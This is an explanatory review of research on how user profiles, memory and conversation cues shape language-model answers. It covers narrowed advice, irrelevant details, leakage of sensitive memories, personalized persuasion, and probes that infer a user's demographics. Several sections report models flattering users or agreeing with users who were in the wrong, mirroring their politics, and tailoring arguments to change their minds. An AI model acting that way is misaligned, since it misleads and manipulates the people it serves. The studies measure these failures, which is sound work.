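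Two of the advice questions, about work stress and ways to earn extra income, were studied more closely. In 33 of 40 cases, the answer with a profile contained fewer suggestions than the general one. A teenage musician got only 13% as many.

The missing suggestions varied with users' age, gender and health. For extra income, models steered people aged 22 or under towards online surveys and other small digital tasks, and left out options with more room to grow. They steered women towards selling crafts and freelance photography. People in poor physical health were less likely to hear about consulting, which pays well and which many of them could do. The invented user with diabetes and a tight budget might therefore miss the suggestion that would help most. Some of the significant differences are probably due to chance, since there were 42 suggestions and several attributes to compare, but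 the pattern resembles the unequal treatment that Weeber and colleagues found when a prompt stated the user's group.

*The Basic B*** Effect* (2025) also found narrowing, by comparing a model's choices with a person's own. It gave a model the gender, age, personal characteristics and ten liked pages of each of 1,000 Facebook users, then had it choose between pairs of other pages that the same user had liked. The model's choices were 0.31 standard deviations less diverse in topic than the human baseline, but only 0.09 less diverse by a second measure, the psychological profile of each page's followers. These effects are much smaller than PRISK's, though the task is much simpler.

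### Separating the profile from memory

PRISK tested all four combinations, so Wang and colleagues could fit the factorial equation described earlier. For each problem, they used 200 user-request pairs, with four answers per pair. The table shows the effect of each factor alone and the interaction between the two.

| Outcome | Scale | Profile | Memory | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free of irrelevant details | 1 to 5 | −2.05 | −0.01 | +0.36 |
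| Useful-item recall | 0 to 1 | −0.055 | −0.025 | Positive |
| Free of sycophancy | 1 to 5 | −2.08 | −0.56 | +0.33 |

The profile had a larger effect than memory each time. The positive interactions mean that adding memory to a profile did less harm than the separate effects would predict. For irrelevant details, adding memory offset a little of the profile's harm, giving a combined effect of −2.05 − 0.01 + 0.36 = −1.70. Retrieved passages may have drawn some of the model's attention away from the profile.

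The near-zero effect of memory alone doesn't show that memory is harmless, because the system could skip retrieval and presumably often did for plain factual questions. The profile, by contrast, was always in the prompt.

The recall figures don't fit the main results. An effect of −0.055 means recall fell by 5.5 percentage points, but average recall in the main experiment fell by 37.8 points when models had a profile. The other two effects do match. For example, a fall of 2.05 on a five-point scale is about 51 points out of 100, close to the 49 in the main results. The paper doesn't explain the recall difference, so a profile could narrow the options far less than the headline result suggests.

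#### Reversing the preference

The reversal test mentioned earlier is PRISK's best evidence that models respond to what the profile contains. When the researchers reversed the user's stated preference, 94.8% of answers flipped. Extra text in the prompt could not have caused this, because both versions were about the same length.

In another test, 1,000 requests that had produced a sycophantic answer were each tried with 20 different profiles or memories. For 57.8% of the requests, at least three-quarters of the profiles or memories led to a sycophantic answer. For only 5.5%, a quarter or fewer did. Together, the two tests suggest that nearly any stated preference can bias an answer, and that the content of the preference determines the direction. For example, GPT-5.4 told a user who disliked German idealism that Hegel "often seems to turn insight into fog".

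The profile had a smaller effect on responses to personal disputes from Reddit in which the community had judged the user to be in the wrong. Even without a profile, 67.5% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's responses did not fault the user, and the profile raised this rate by a reported 19.5%.

### Why models use details they don't need

*OP-Bench* (Hu, Long and colleagues, 2026) tested six models with four memory systems and without memory, using 1,700 questions about 20 users with long conversation histories. Overall scores were 26.2% to 61.1% lower with memory than for the same model without it.

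Some questions had nothing to do with the user's interests. For example, a cooking enthusiast asked how HTTP differs from HTTPS. The memory systems still retrieved many entries, most of them only weakly similar to the question. Such systems usually return the closest matches they have, even when they should return nothing.

A stricter similarity threshold would remove many of those entries, but it would not help with what Hu and colleagues call baiting questions, which seem to be about the user but aren't. For example, the invented user might ask how the discovery of insulin changed hospitals in the 1920s. A search would find the note about diabetes and rate it highly similar, even though the answer is the same for everyone. In MemU, one of the memory systems, the average similarity between baiting questions and retrieved entries was around 80%.

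Once the entries are in the prompt, models weight them heavily. As a model writes each token, it assigns numerical weights, called attention, to the earlier tokens. Hu and colleagues found that models gave retrieved memories more than twice as much attention as the user's question, even after adjusting for length. Attention shows where a model draws information from, but a high weight doesn't prove that the text changed the answer.

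GPT-4o-mini's scores show how much the choice of memory system matters. In the first two columns, as in PRISK's score for irrelevant details, an assistant without memory scores nearly perfectly. The third column measures how much answers to related questions differ, and its baseline is not near-perfect because an assistant without memory can also repeat itself. The last column comes from a separate test of whether the system could recall facts about the user.

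| Memory system | Unrelated questions | Baiting questions | Variety of answers | Recall of facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.9 | 99.6 | 71.9 | – |
| Simple retrieval | 77.6 | 59.0 | 63.3 | 48.7% |
| Mem0 | 48.2 | 46.2 | 56.0 | 6.1% |
| MemU | 38.0 | 37.4 | 54.0 | 56.8% |
| MEMOS | 42.7 | 36.6 | 54.7 | 77.9% |

Simple retrieval harmed answers the least. The more elaborate systems summarize information about a person, and a summary such as "loves cooking" is easy to work into almost any answer. More irrelevant details did not always come with better recall. Mem0 recalled almost nothing correctly and still did far worse than simple retrieval on unrelated questions.

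Feng, Gan and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?*, point to another cause, which is that words in the prompt become more likely to appear in the answer, whether or not they are relevant. When a user asked for a present for a cat, words from an unrelated preference, such as "reunion" and "lively", became more probable, and the suggestions shifted towards a party.

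### What makes a detail relevant?

These tests use different rules for when an assistant should use a user attribute. PRISK's judge checks whether the answer needs the attribute. Claude Haiku 4.5 failed by that standard when it told a retired police officer that gross domestic product measures an economy's health much as crime statistics measure a city's safety. The ordinary instruction in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* allows the model to personalize the framing or examples of a factual answer, so the police analogy would be acceptable under it.

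*Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* recommends using personal information only when it meaningfully improves the response. This standard is more permissive than using it only when the answer requires it, because a personalized analogy can improve an explanation that is already correct. It is also harder to apply, because someone has to judge the improvement and people's tastes differ.

#### Ignore, support or dominate

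A yes-or-no rule treats a vegetarian diet and a fondness for spicy food alike, though a restaurant suggestion can overlook only one of them without serious harm. RPEval, the test set that Feng and colleagues built, uses three grades instead:

- Ignore: the preference does not improve the answer and may mislead, like a love of blue when choosing books.
- Support: the preference can improve the answer, but general suggestions are fine too, like a taste for spicy food when choosing a restaurant.
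- Dominate: the answer must respect the preference or it will be wrong or unacceptable, like a vegetarian diet when choosing a meal.

For the invented user's dinner, diabetes would dominate. For the balance sheet, the model should ignore all three attributes.

The researchers gave models and people one preference and one request at a time and asked for the grade. They explicitly instructed the models to consider whether the preference applied.

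| Share graded correctly | Ignore | Support | Dominate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 86% | 100% | 98% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6% | 84% | 24% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 38% | 78% | 82% |
| GPT-4.1 | 28% | 34% | 96% |
| GPT-5 | 12% | 58% | 82% |

Models were far worse than people at recognizing that a preference didn't matter. When given several preferences at once, people graded the whole set correctly 73% of the time, and no model exceeded 6%. The human figures may be too high, because Feng and colleagues discarded cases where an annotator still disagreed with the label, which probably removed many borderline ones.

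They also conclude that more capable models are worse at ignoring irrelevant preferences. GPT-5 did score below GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3, but the smallest model, Qwen2.5-7B, scored lowest. Four models from three companies are too few to establish a trend, and all four are now old.

To decide which grade applies, Feng and colleagues suggest reasoning backwards from how the user phrased the request. If i is what the user wants, q the request and m the stored preferences, then:

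P(i | q, m) ∝ P(q | i, m) × P(i | m)

The last term is how likely the user is to want something in general, given their preferences. The middle term is how likely they would be to phrase the request this way if they wanted it. Suppose someone who loves music with a strong beat asks for audio to fall asleep to. Their taste makes drums more likely in general, but the middle term is tiny because a person who wanted drums would be very unlikely to ask for help sleeping. A search based on similarity doesn't account for this, because it matches the preference to the request only on the basis that both are about music.

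A method built on this formula fixed about 80% of a set of failures from a large commercial assistant. Simply reminding the model to check whether each preference applied made its answers to those cases worse, raising the average severity of errors from 1.9 to 3.3 on a scale from 0 to 5. The reminder may have made the model focus more on the preferences. In PRISK, by contrast, asking models to reflect before answering removed many irrelevant details but restored little of the lost recall.

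#### Different areas of life

Relevance can also depend on which area of life a fact comes from. Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *PersistBench*, sort memories into areas such as health, work, money and relationships, and count it as leakage when a fact from one area inappropriately affects an answer about another. An assistant can still use a fact from another area if it is useful, such as the user's budget when answering a question about dinner.

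The tests covered 18 models, with 4 to 16 memories in the system prompt. In 200 cases testing for leakage of irrelevant memories into answers, the median failure rate was 53%, with rates from 4% for GPT-5.2 to 91% for a reasoning version of Qwen3. Memories of education and formative experiences leaked most into answers to health questions. In 200 separate cases about sycophancy, the median failure rate was about 97%.

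The researchers used a search procedure to find combinations of memories and requests that made models fail, and kept the most effective ones, so these rates don't describe everyday use. A model also failed a case if any one of its three answers was bad. If the three answers fail independently at the same rate in every case, a 53% failure rate means that about 22% of single answers are bad, since 1 − (1 − 0.22)³ ≈ 0.53. Answers to the same prompt tend to go wrong together, so the real share is probably between 22% and 53%. As a control, the researchers swapped memories at random between cases, which cut failures to between a half and a twelfth of the original rate. Most of the leakage therefore depended on which memories were paired with which request.

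*PersistBench* also includes 100 requests for which a memory is useful, to catch models that avoid leakage by ignoring all memories. GPT-4o leaked in 13% of cases but failed to make full use of helpful memories in 53%. The corresponding rates for Claude Opus 4.5 were 18% and 2%. Across all the models, the two failure rates were only weakly related (a correlation of −0.38), so a model that leaks less does not necessarily make worse use of helpful memories.

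How the memories are organized also matters a little. In *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory*, Hannoon, Zhao and colleagues (2026) grouped the same memories by area of life instead of putting them in a single list. The best grouping reduced leakage by 8.8% on average across seven models.

#### Relevant but unwelcome

A fact can be true and related to the request but still unwelcome. Someone who asks for a hotel may not want a reminder of their interest in cosmetic surgery, even if some hotels would suit a patient in recovery. In *PersonaMem-v3*, Jiang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) tested whether assistants hold back such facts, using histories of 200 users built from more than a million anonymized social media interactions. The table shows the range of scores, out of 100, across eight combinations of model and memory. The best combination scored only 53.7 on the whole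 benchmark, which also covers recommendations and tasks done for the user.

| The assistant should | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Answer a general question without personal details | 74.9 | 87.3 |
| Avoid raising a sensitive event, such as a divorce or illness | 38.0 | 77.3 |
| Leave out information that the user has excluded or that would be awkward | 59.7 | 83.4 |
| Stop recommending the same topic in a feed | 59.8 | 84.7 |
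| Stop returning to the same preference in a chat | 80.5 | 98.2 |

The assistants had the most trouble with sensitive events. Gemini-3.5-Flash scored 38.0 when it read the user's full history, and 36.6% of its answers revealed private information. When it read its own summary of that history instead, the share fell to 6.5%.

The effect of a summary varied by model. On the first three tasks together, it raised Gemini-3.5-Flash's score from 57.0 to 69.9 but lowered GPT-5.5's from 75.4 to 71.0. Jiang and colleagues suggest that GPT-5.5 treats everything in a tidy profile as safe to use, while Gemini-3.5-Flash treats it more as background. When they swapped the two models' summaries, both models showed more restraint with the one GPT-5.5 had written. So which facts a profile includes and how it words them affect how a model uses them, even when the underlying history is the same.

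## Does a profile make the assistant agree with the user or persuade them better?

A profile often makes an assistant more likely to agree with its user, but it seems to add much less to the assistant's ability to change the user's mind.

Agreement can mean approving of what the user did or mirroring what the user thinks. Suppose the invented user cancels on a friend's birthday dinner an hour beforehand to save money, then asks the assistant whether that was wrong. If the assistant finds no fault, it is approving of the user's conduct. If the user asks how a government could pay for healthcare and the assistant's explanation leans towards the user's politics, the assistant is mirroring their views, even if it doesn't praise them. PRISK's sycophancy scores mostly measure mirroring.

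### "Was I wrong?"

Jain, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, studied both kinds of agreement using real conversations. For two weeks, 38 students in the United States asked a chatbot built on GPT-4.1 Mini their everyday questions. Each student sent an average of 90 messages in one continuous conversation of about 34,000 tokens.

The researchers then asked five models for advice on ten personal conflicts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and readers decide who was at fault. In all ten, readers had blamed the person asking. One poster had taken a free hotel room during a 17-hour layover while a friend without a visa had to stay in the airport. Another had brought dishes with animal products to a vegan friend's dinner.

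Each model answered with no context, with unrelated conversations generated by ChatGPT, with a student's own conversation, and with a memory profile. A model created the memory profile by summarizing the student's personality from the conversation in at most 20 sentences. An answer counted as sycophantic if it gave no hint that the asker had done something wrong. The last three columns give the estimated change in percentage points, and a dash means Jain and colleagues report no significant change.

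| Model | Sycophantic answers without context | Unrelated conversations | Student's own conversation | Memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +9 | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | – | +2 | +33 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +5 | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +15 | +25 | – |
| GPT-5.1 | 41% | – | – | – |

For Gemini 2.5 Pro, a memory profile would raise the share of sycophantic answers from 30% to about 75%. GPT-5.1, the newest of the five models, did not change significantly with either kind of personal context, so the effect is not inevitable. Llama 4 Scout's figures are the least reliable because it produced gibberish with many of the long conversations, and the researchers had to exclude 38% of the students' conversations and 55% of the unrelated ones.

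#### The facts or the instruction?

In the first three models, the raw conversation raised agreement far less than the memory profile did, even though it contains everything that went into the profile. Jain and colleagues suggest that the instruction to personalize may matter more than the information about the user. The prompt with the memory profile told the model to pick out the user's key personality traits and use them in its answer.

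Some of their other results fit this explanation. The models did not agree more often with students whose personality they had described accurately, and the students' gender and politics made no significant difference. In three models, even conversations unrelated to the student raised agreement.

But the memory profile also differed from the raw conversation in other ways. It was much shorter, and it turned two weeks of questions about coursework, food and money into a description of someone's character. The study had no instruction-only control to separate these causes, so the suggestion is untested. It is plausible, though, because such an instruction may by itself have made people less willing to take advice in the DeepMind trial.

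#### How wrong were the askers?

GPT-4o judged which answers were sycophantic. Its judgments matched the majority verdict of three human annotators on 81.5% of 300 answers. The annotators agreed with one another only 75.2% of the time on average, so GPT-4o was probably about as reliable as a person.

The scenarios are a bigger concern. Reddit readers had judged the original posts, but the models read versions that ChatGPT had shortened to at most 100 words, with partners turned into friends and the poster's age and gender removed. In one version, the asker keeps finding a friend's hair in the food she cooks and suggests that she wear a hairnet. Many people wouldn't call that wrong, so the rates without context, from 30% to 73%, probably include some reasonable answers. The increases are harder to dismiss because only the context changed.

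### Mirroring the user's politics

To measure the second kind of agreement, each student read pairs of short explanations on ten US political topics, such as immigration and taxes. A model had written one explanation in each pair with the student's conversation in its prompt and the other without it. The students rated how closely each explanation matched their own views on a scale from 1 to 4.

On its own, the conversation made no significant difference. It changed the average rating by +0.18 for Claude Sonnet 4 and by −0.04 for GPT-4.1 Mini. The researchers also had each model guess the student's politics, and the student rated the guess. GPT-4.1 Mini was at least somewhat accurate for 71% of students and Claude Sonnet 4 for 45%. In simplified form, the analysis used this equation:

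rating = β₁C + β₂CU + other terms

C is 1 if the model had the conversation and 0 if not. U is the accuracy of the model's guess, from −2 for very inaccurate to +2 for very accurate, and 0 if the model declined to guess. The estimate of β₂ was 0.20 for Claude and 0.12 for GPT-4.1 Mini. A model's explanations were therefore closer to the student's views when its guess was very accurate than when it made no guess, by about 0.4 points for Claude and 0.24 for GPT-4.1 Mini.

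This makes sense, since a model can't deliberately mirror views it hasn't inferred. But the equation has no separate term for U, which could inflate the result. For example, one model described a student as a pragmatic centrist, while another found only technical and professional subjects in the same conversation and declined to guess. A moderate student would rate the first guess as accurate and might also like the model's ordinary explanations, whether or not it had seen the conversation. That would count as mirroring in the equation. Comparing each student's two ratings directly would avoid the problem.

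Jain and colleagues did not test memory profiles on political questions, so it is unknown whether the profiles would increase mirroring as much as they increased approval of the user's conduct.

### Whose profile matters?

The 13-condition experiment by Bhattacharjee and colleagues used another person's profile as a control, which the student study lacked. It also did not penalize a model for agreeing with a user who was right. The automatic grader matched the majority human judgment on 92% of 299 answers.

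The user's own profile raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points, while another person's profile raised it by 0.35 points, which could easily be chance (95% interval −0.08 to +0.77). Whether the profile matches the user therefore matters far more than whether the prompt contains a profile at all.

Earlier conversations had a different effect. Compared with an equally long conversation about maths, science and coding, the user's own conversation raised inappropriate agreement by 3.16 points, a very different person's raised it by 3.67, and a mixture in which only about a tenth of the text was personal raised it by 3.83. Personal conversation seems to make models more agreeable whoever it is about, even in small amounts, and this may be because it sets a friendlier tone.

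The technical conversation slightly reduced inappropriate agreement, while the unrelated conversations in the student study, which were about general facts and writing tasks, increased agreement in three models. The kind of conversation may therefore matter more than its length, but the two studies also used mostly different models.

#### Why the match matters

Each message fits one invented person, so it may clash with anyone else's profile. The result therefore shows that a profile relevant to the message increases agreement, but not that models defer to users just for having the right name and age.

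The profile in this experiment was a one-paragraph description, and no instruction to personalize appears in the published design. If there was none, facts about the user can raise agreement on their own. The larger increases in the student study could still be largely due to its instruction.

Some profiles described people who disliked disagreement or wanted support for their views, but there is only weak evidence that models took this as a request to agree. A profile increased agreement slightly more for people whose descriptions suggested that they wanted validation, by about 7% in the odds for each standard deviation, which is too little to account for most of the effect.

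All 14 models became more agreeable with a matched profile, with increases ranging from 0.3 points for Claude Opus 4.6 to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. The increase was largest for claims about the nature of AI (11.6 points), compared with 5.2 for factual claims and 6.0 for users' beliefs about themselves. It was almost the same for high-stakes and medium-stakes claims, so it did not shrink when the risk to the user was greater. The researchers had turned off extended reasoning, and turning it on might make the increases larger or smaller.

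#### Agreeableness from training

Even without a profile, the models' rates of inappropriate agreement ranged from 0.18% to 47.88%, so a profile adds to a tendency that already differs greatly between models. Bhattacharjee and colleagues looked for the causes of this tendency in two parts of training.

Developers often train models on human choices between two answers. If people usually chose the more flattering one, models would learn to flatter. In three large datasets, people chose the more agreeable answer more often than the less agreeable one, but by only 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points. The gap was often widest where agreement was appropriate.

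Personal advice may be an exception. When users made unsound claims about morals or relationships, the gap in favor of the answer that agreed more was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, where visitors to a public site compare models. In Community Alignment, a dataset designed to capture diverse values, the gap was −2.3 points, a slight preference for the answer that agreed less. How much a model learns to agree with such claims could depend heavily on whose choices its developer collects.

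Developers also use AI judges to score answers during training. The researchers had a model write scoring rules for values such as empathy and supportiveness. The rules for social harmony favoured answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". The team then trained a small Llama model on rules that emphasized either one of 20 values or its opposite. Inappropriate agreement averaged 39.9% when the rules emphasized the value and 36.9% when they emphasized its opposite.

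They had chosen those 20 values because these seemed likely to encourage sycophancy. With 20 random values, the difference went in both directions. The experiment shows that well-meant scoring rules can teach a model to agree too much, but it doesn't show how much this happened in the assistants people use.

### What can a persuader gain from a profile?

When a model agrees with a user, it doesn't change the user's opinion. A model could also use a profile to choose arguments meant to change that opinion. For example, it might stress cost to someone on a tight budget and fairness to someone who cares most about fairness.

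The possible gain depends on how much people differ. Suppose that argument k would move person i's opinion by mᵢₖ points. A model that knows nothing about its listeners can do no better than use the argument with the highest average effect. A model that knew everything could choose the best argument for each person. The difference between them is:

G = averageᵢ(maxₖ mᵢₖ) − maxₖ(averageᵢ mᵢₖ)

If half of the listeners would move 6 points after hearing an argument about cost and 4 after hearing one about fairness, and the other half would do the reverse, then using either argument on everyone moves opinion by an average of 5 points. Giving each person the argument that works better on them moves it by 6, so G, the gain from matching, is 1 point. If the same argument works best on everybody, G is zero, no matter how much information the model has about them. A real profile would achieve less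 than G, because it gives only partial evidence of which argument will work.

#### Ads for a personality

Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024), in *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, found that tailoring messages to people made the messages more persuasive across four studies with 1,788 participants. In the first study, GPT-3 wrote pairs of iPhone ads for opposite personalities, such as an enthusiastic extravert and someone reserved and quiet. The 120 participants rated which ad in each pair was more effective and filled in a personality questionnaire.

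People who were more extraverted preferred the ad written for extraverts, and the pattern was similar for openness and conscientiousness, but not for agreeableness. A second group of 471 people showed the same pattern with smaller effects. Telling people that an AI had written the ads to suit particular personalities made no significant difference.

These comparisons set an ad written for a person's personality against one written for the opposite personality, so people may have disliked the wrong ad more than they liked the right one. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (2026) added a generic message to the comparison and found evidence of a penalty for mismatched messages. Falsely personalized donation appeals consistently did worse than both generic and correctly personalized ones. Correctly personalized appeals raised more money than generic ones in the second study but not in the first.

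Rating an ad as effective is also different from being persuaded by it. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) treats the two as separate outcomes. It describes experiments with charity chatbots in which changing the chatbot's emotional language or personality affected trust and empathy but did not consistently affect donations.

#### Debates with GPT-4

Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, measured opinions before and after a debate. They assigned 900 people in the United States to argue for or against a proposition, such as "Students should wear school uniforms." The opponent was another participant or GPT-4. In half the conditions, the opponent received the person's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation.

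GPT-4 with the six attributes raised the odds of greater agreement by 81.2% compared with a human opponent who had no personal information. Without the attributes, it raised the odds by 21.9%, which was not statistically significant. The attributes did not measurably help human opponents, though they had little time to read and use them.

The relevant comparison is between the two versions of GPT-4. Dividing 1.812 by 1.219 gives 1.49, so the attributes raised GPT-4's odds by about 49%. The published P value of 0.04 for this difference implies a 95% range from roughly 2% to more than 100%. The experiment is therefore decent evidence of some benefit, but the size of that benefit is very uncertain.

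The personalized version had an extra instruction to use the information "astutely" to make its arguments more convincing, so the benefit could come partly from the instruction, as with agreement. GPT-4's writing style barely differed between the two versions, and Salvi and colleagues suspect that the attributes affected which issues it raised.

#### Conversations with 77,000 people

The largest experiment found a much smaller effect. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom discuss politics with one of 19 models. Participants rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

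In some versions, the researchers put the participant's starting opinion and written reasons for it in the prompt. In others, they used this information and nine further facts, including age, gender, education, ideology and party, to train the model or to select its most persuasive replies.

On average, personal information moved opinions by an extra 0.43 points (95% interval 0.22 to 0.64), and no method added more than one point. An average persuasive conversation moved them by 9.4 points, so the personal information accounted for about a twentieth of that. Other choices mattered more:

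| Change | Extra movement in opinion, in points |
|---|---|
| Give the model personal information | 0.43 |
| Use a model trained with ten times as much computing | 1.59 |
| Tell the model to use facts and evidence, not just to be persuasive | 2.29 |
| Select the most persuasive replies, in open models | 2.32 |
| Hold a conversation instead of showing one message | 2.94 to 3.60 |
| Replace the August 2024 version of GPT-4o with the March 2025 version | 3.50 |

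The gain from selecting replies was only 0.63 points in models that companies had already trained for chat, a little more than the gain from personal information.

The models persuaded mainly by presenting many claims that sounded like evidence. Each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more opinion change. But the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was less accurate when told to use facts and evidence. A model with web search rated 62% of its claims accurate under that instruction, compared with 78% under other instructions. A model that has no user profile but makes many doubtful claims may therefore pose a greater risk of political manipulation than one given the user's age and party.

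### Why the experiments disagree

Hackenburg and colleagues gave models more relevant information than Salvi and colleagues did, including the person's own reasons for their opinion, but found a smaller benefit. The amount of personal data therefore doesn't explain the difference between their results.

Chance may explain part of it. The debate experiment had 150 debates for each version of GPT-4, so only a fairly large difference was likely to reach statistical significance. If the true benefit were small, most experiments of that size would find no significant difference, and those that did would tend to overestimate the benefit.

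The format probably matters too. In the debates, GPT-4 wrote only one or two sentences at each stage, so it had to choose its arguments carefully. Conversations in the larger experiment averaged seven turns, so the models could make many arguments, and one might suit the listener by chance. People could also explain their views along the way, which would give a model without personal information much of what the other model had from the start. Earlier conversation similarly made the profile less influential in the experiment by Bhattacharjee and colleagues.

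The debates were also unusual because the researchers assigned sides at random, so participants often argued for positions they didn't hold. In every condition except personalized GPT-4, they tended to end up closer to their assigned side. Some of GPT-4's advantage may therefore have come from keeping participants from persuading themselves of the side they were arguing, which is rarely an issue in an ordinary chat.

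Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, report an earlier experiment in which tailoring single political messages to people's demographic attributes did not make them more persuasive. A profile might be expected to help more with a single message than in a conversation, because the model cannot learn from replies. Hackenburg and Margetts caution that they tested one model with one style of prompt and that stronger models might do better.

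Research from 2026 has not settled the question. The donation experiments found a benefit in one of two studies. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) found that AI could persuade people better than expert humans, using a prompt that focused on providing information. This supports the view that a model can be highly persuasive with the right strategy, but it doesn't isolate the effect of a profile.

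Results for political opinions may also not apply well to other subjects. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) points out that research on fitting a chatbot's arguments to a user's background has concentrated on politics, where people usually already have an opinion. The invented user may have no firm view about which glucose monitor to buy. An assistant that knows about the user's diabetes and tight budget could influence that choice more than it could influence a vote, and it could use those facts either to find the best monitor or to sell a worse one.

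## What does an assistant without a profile still learn or guess about its user?

An assistant without a user profile can still learn or guess a lot about its user from the conversation. The subject of a request, its wording and even a single emoji can change a language model's internal estimate of who the user is, which can change its answer. Some of these guesses are right and some follow stereotypes. When a model has to write about someone it knows little about, it often invents details.

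### Guesses inside the model

As a language model reads, each of its layers turns every token into a long list of numbers called an activation. These numbers have no labels, but researchers can check whether they carry a particular fact by training a probe, a simple formula that predicts the fact from the activation. If x is the activation and θ is the probe's list of weights, the estimated probability that the user belongs to some group, such as older adults, is:

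p = σ(θ · x)

The function σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1.

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, trained probes for age, gender, education and socioeconomic status on a version of Llama 2. They generated 13,900 conversations by having language models play users from different groups. After the user's last message, they added an unfinished sentence, such as "I think the age of this user is", and read the model's activation at that sentence's last token. On conversations not used in training, the best probes were 94% to 98% accurate.

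A probe can find information that the model never uses, so Chen and colleagues also changed the activations to see whether the answers would change:

x′ = x + N × v

Here v is a direction that represents one group, taken from the weights of a second set of probes, and N sets the strength of the push. The model answered 30 questions per attribute under opposite settings, such as high and low socioeconomic status. GPT-4 correctly matched the answers to their settings for 93% to 100% of the questions. Asked about travel to Hawaii, the model at first suggested both direct and connecting flights. With the setting at low socioeconomic status, it answered that there were no direct flights.

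Chen and colleagues then let 19 people use a chatbot with a dashboard that showed these estimates. After six turns, the estimates for age, gender and education were right 78% of the time on average. A fixed guess of "college-educated adult woman" would have been right more often, about 86% of the time, because all 19 people had at least a college degree and nearly all were between 18 and 34. Over whole conversations, the estimates were more accurate for men (70.4%) than for women (58.6%). Three participants found that they got more detailed answers after setting their gender to male.

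#### Soup, slang and emojis

Language models wrote the training conversations, so the probes may have learned those models' stereotypes along with the attributes. In *Reading Between the Prompts*, Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025) avoided this by training probes only on introductions that either stated an attribute or gave no information. They then had simulated users talk to three open-weight models about foods, drinks, hobbies and character traits, some of them stereotypical of a group.

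After six rounds of stereotypically Asian topics, such as miso soup, the probe classified the user as Asian in 98.8% of conversations with Gemma 2, compared with 7.4% after neutral topics. For Llama 3.1, the shares were 24.6% and zero. Yet when the user asked, "What is my race?", no model named the stereotyped group more than 2% of the time. Asking an assistant what it has guessed is therefore a poor way to find out. The guess was more likely to show up indirectly, as when Llama filled a story about the user's own culture with Korean street food and K-pop.

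Inferences were more accurate when users stated an attribute, but some were still wrong. Llama's probe assigned the wrong gender in up to 38.6% of conversations where the user had stated one gender and then discussed topics stereotypical of another.

Yan, Wu and Le (2026), in *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, connected the activations more closely to the answers. They gave five models pairs of conversations that differed only in demographic cues, then asked for five movies. For each pair they measured how far the cues had moved the activation A at the last token:

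s = ‖A(with cues) − A(neutral)‖ / ‖A(request alone)‖

In conditions where cues had a clear effect, a larger s usually went with a larger change in the recommendations, with correlations of up to 0.87. Cues suggesting a Black user or a child changed the recommendations in all five models, while cues suggesting a White user changed them in none.

A correlation like this could arise simply because a more unusual conversation changes both quantities more. Better evidence is that removing the direction associated with a cue from the model's activations while it wrote its answer reduced the cue's influence for some models and attributes. Telling the model to ignore demographics was often less effective and sometimes increased stereotyping.

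Very small cues can change what an assistant guesses about its user. *What gives you away*, an experiment published on a forum, tested 520 pairs of messages that differed by a single edit. Adding one emoji changed the gender estimate in 15% of the relevant messages, always from male to female. A word about price, such as "cheapest" or "five-star", changed the estimate of socioeconomic status in 27% of pairs. British spelling made almost no difference.

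The probe in that experiment also defaulted strongly to male. It put the probability that the user was male at 94% after a neutral question, and still at about 50% after "As a mum of three". At least part of this default seems to come from the model rather than the probe, because the model guessed male 78% of the time when the experimenter asked it directly after a neutral message. The main model had only 3 billion parameters, and a larger one would presumably do better with the mother of three.

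### How accurate are the guesses?

A model can infer much more when someone instructs it to. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) gives the example of a short post in which the writer complains about traffic near "the Industrial Area roundabout" and crowds before Maghrib, the Muslim sunset prayer. The writer also remembers coming home from school in 2010 and watching the Asian Games. The place name and the prayer point to Doha, and someone who was at school in 2010 is probably about 28 to 33 now.

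In the best-known measurement, *Beyond Memorization* (Staab et al., 2023) tested how well nine models could guess personal attributes from Reddit comments. GPT-4's first guess was right 85.5% of the time overall and 86% of the time for location. According to the survey *Privacy Issues in Large Language Models* (2023), the data consisted of 520 profiles that people had labelled by hand with eight attributes, including age, occupation and income. A guess therefore counted as right if it matched the human label, even though the label may have been wrong about the writer. In a separate test, a chatbot that tried to draw the information out of its user in conversation got 59.2% right.

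Results from real chats are more relevant to an assistant. In *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, Zaman and Garimella (2026) used the complete ChatGPT histories of 1,057 people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan, who also reported their age, gender and country. They removed messages in which users gave demographic details about themselves, then had Llama 3.3 guess those traits from the rest. The table gives F1 scores, which account for both missed cases and false alarms, with 1 being a perfect score.

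| Attribute | Always guessing the most common group | Conventional statistical model | Llama 3.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 0.26 | 0.52 | 0.86 |
| Gender | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| Age bracket | 0.23 | 0.48 | 0.51 |

Country was the easiest trait to guess, partly because writing in Portuguese points strongly to Brazil. The language model was only slightly better than a conventional model at guessing age. For a smaller group of 212 Indian users, the language model scored 0.78 on education, 0.71 on religion, 0.56 on income and 0.52 on voting preference.

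For the typical user, the first 5% of the history was enough for a correct and stable guess of gender and country, while age took a median of 70%. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (Zaman and Hoque, 2026), which studied the same group, reports that the median user had sent 427 prompts. That makes 5% about 20 messages, which one long conversation could contain.

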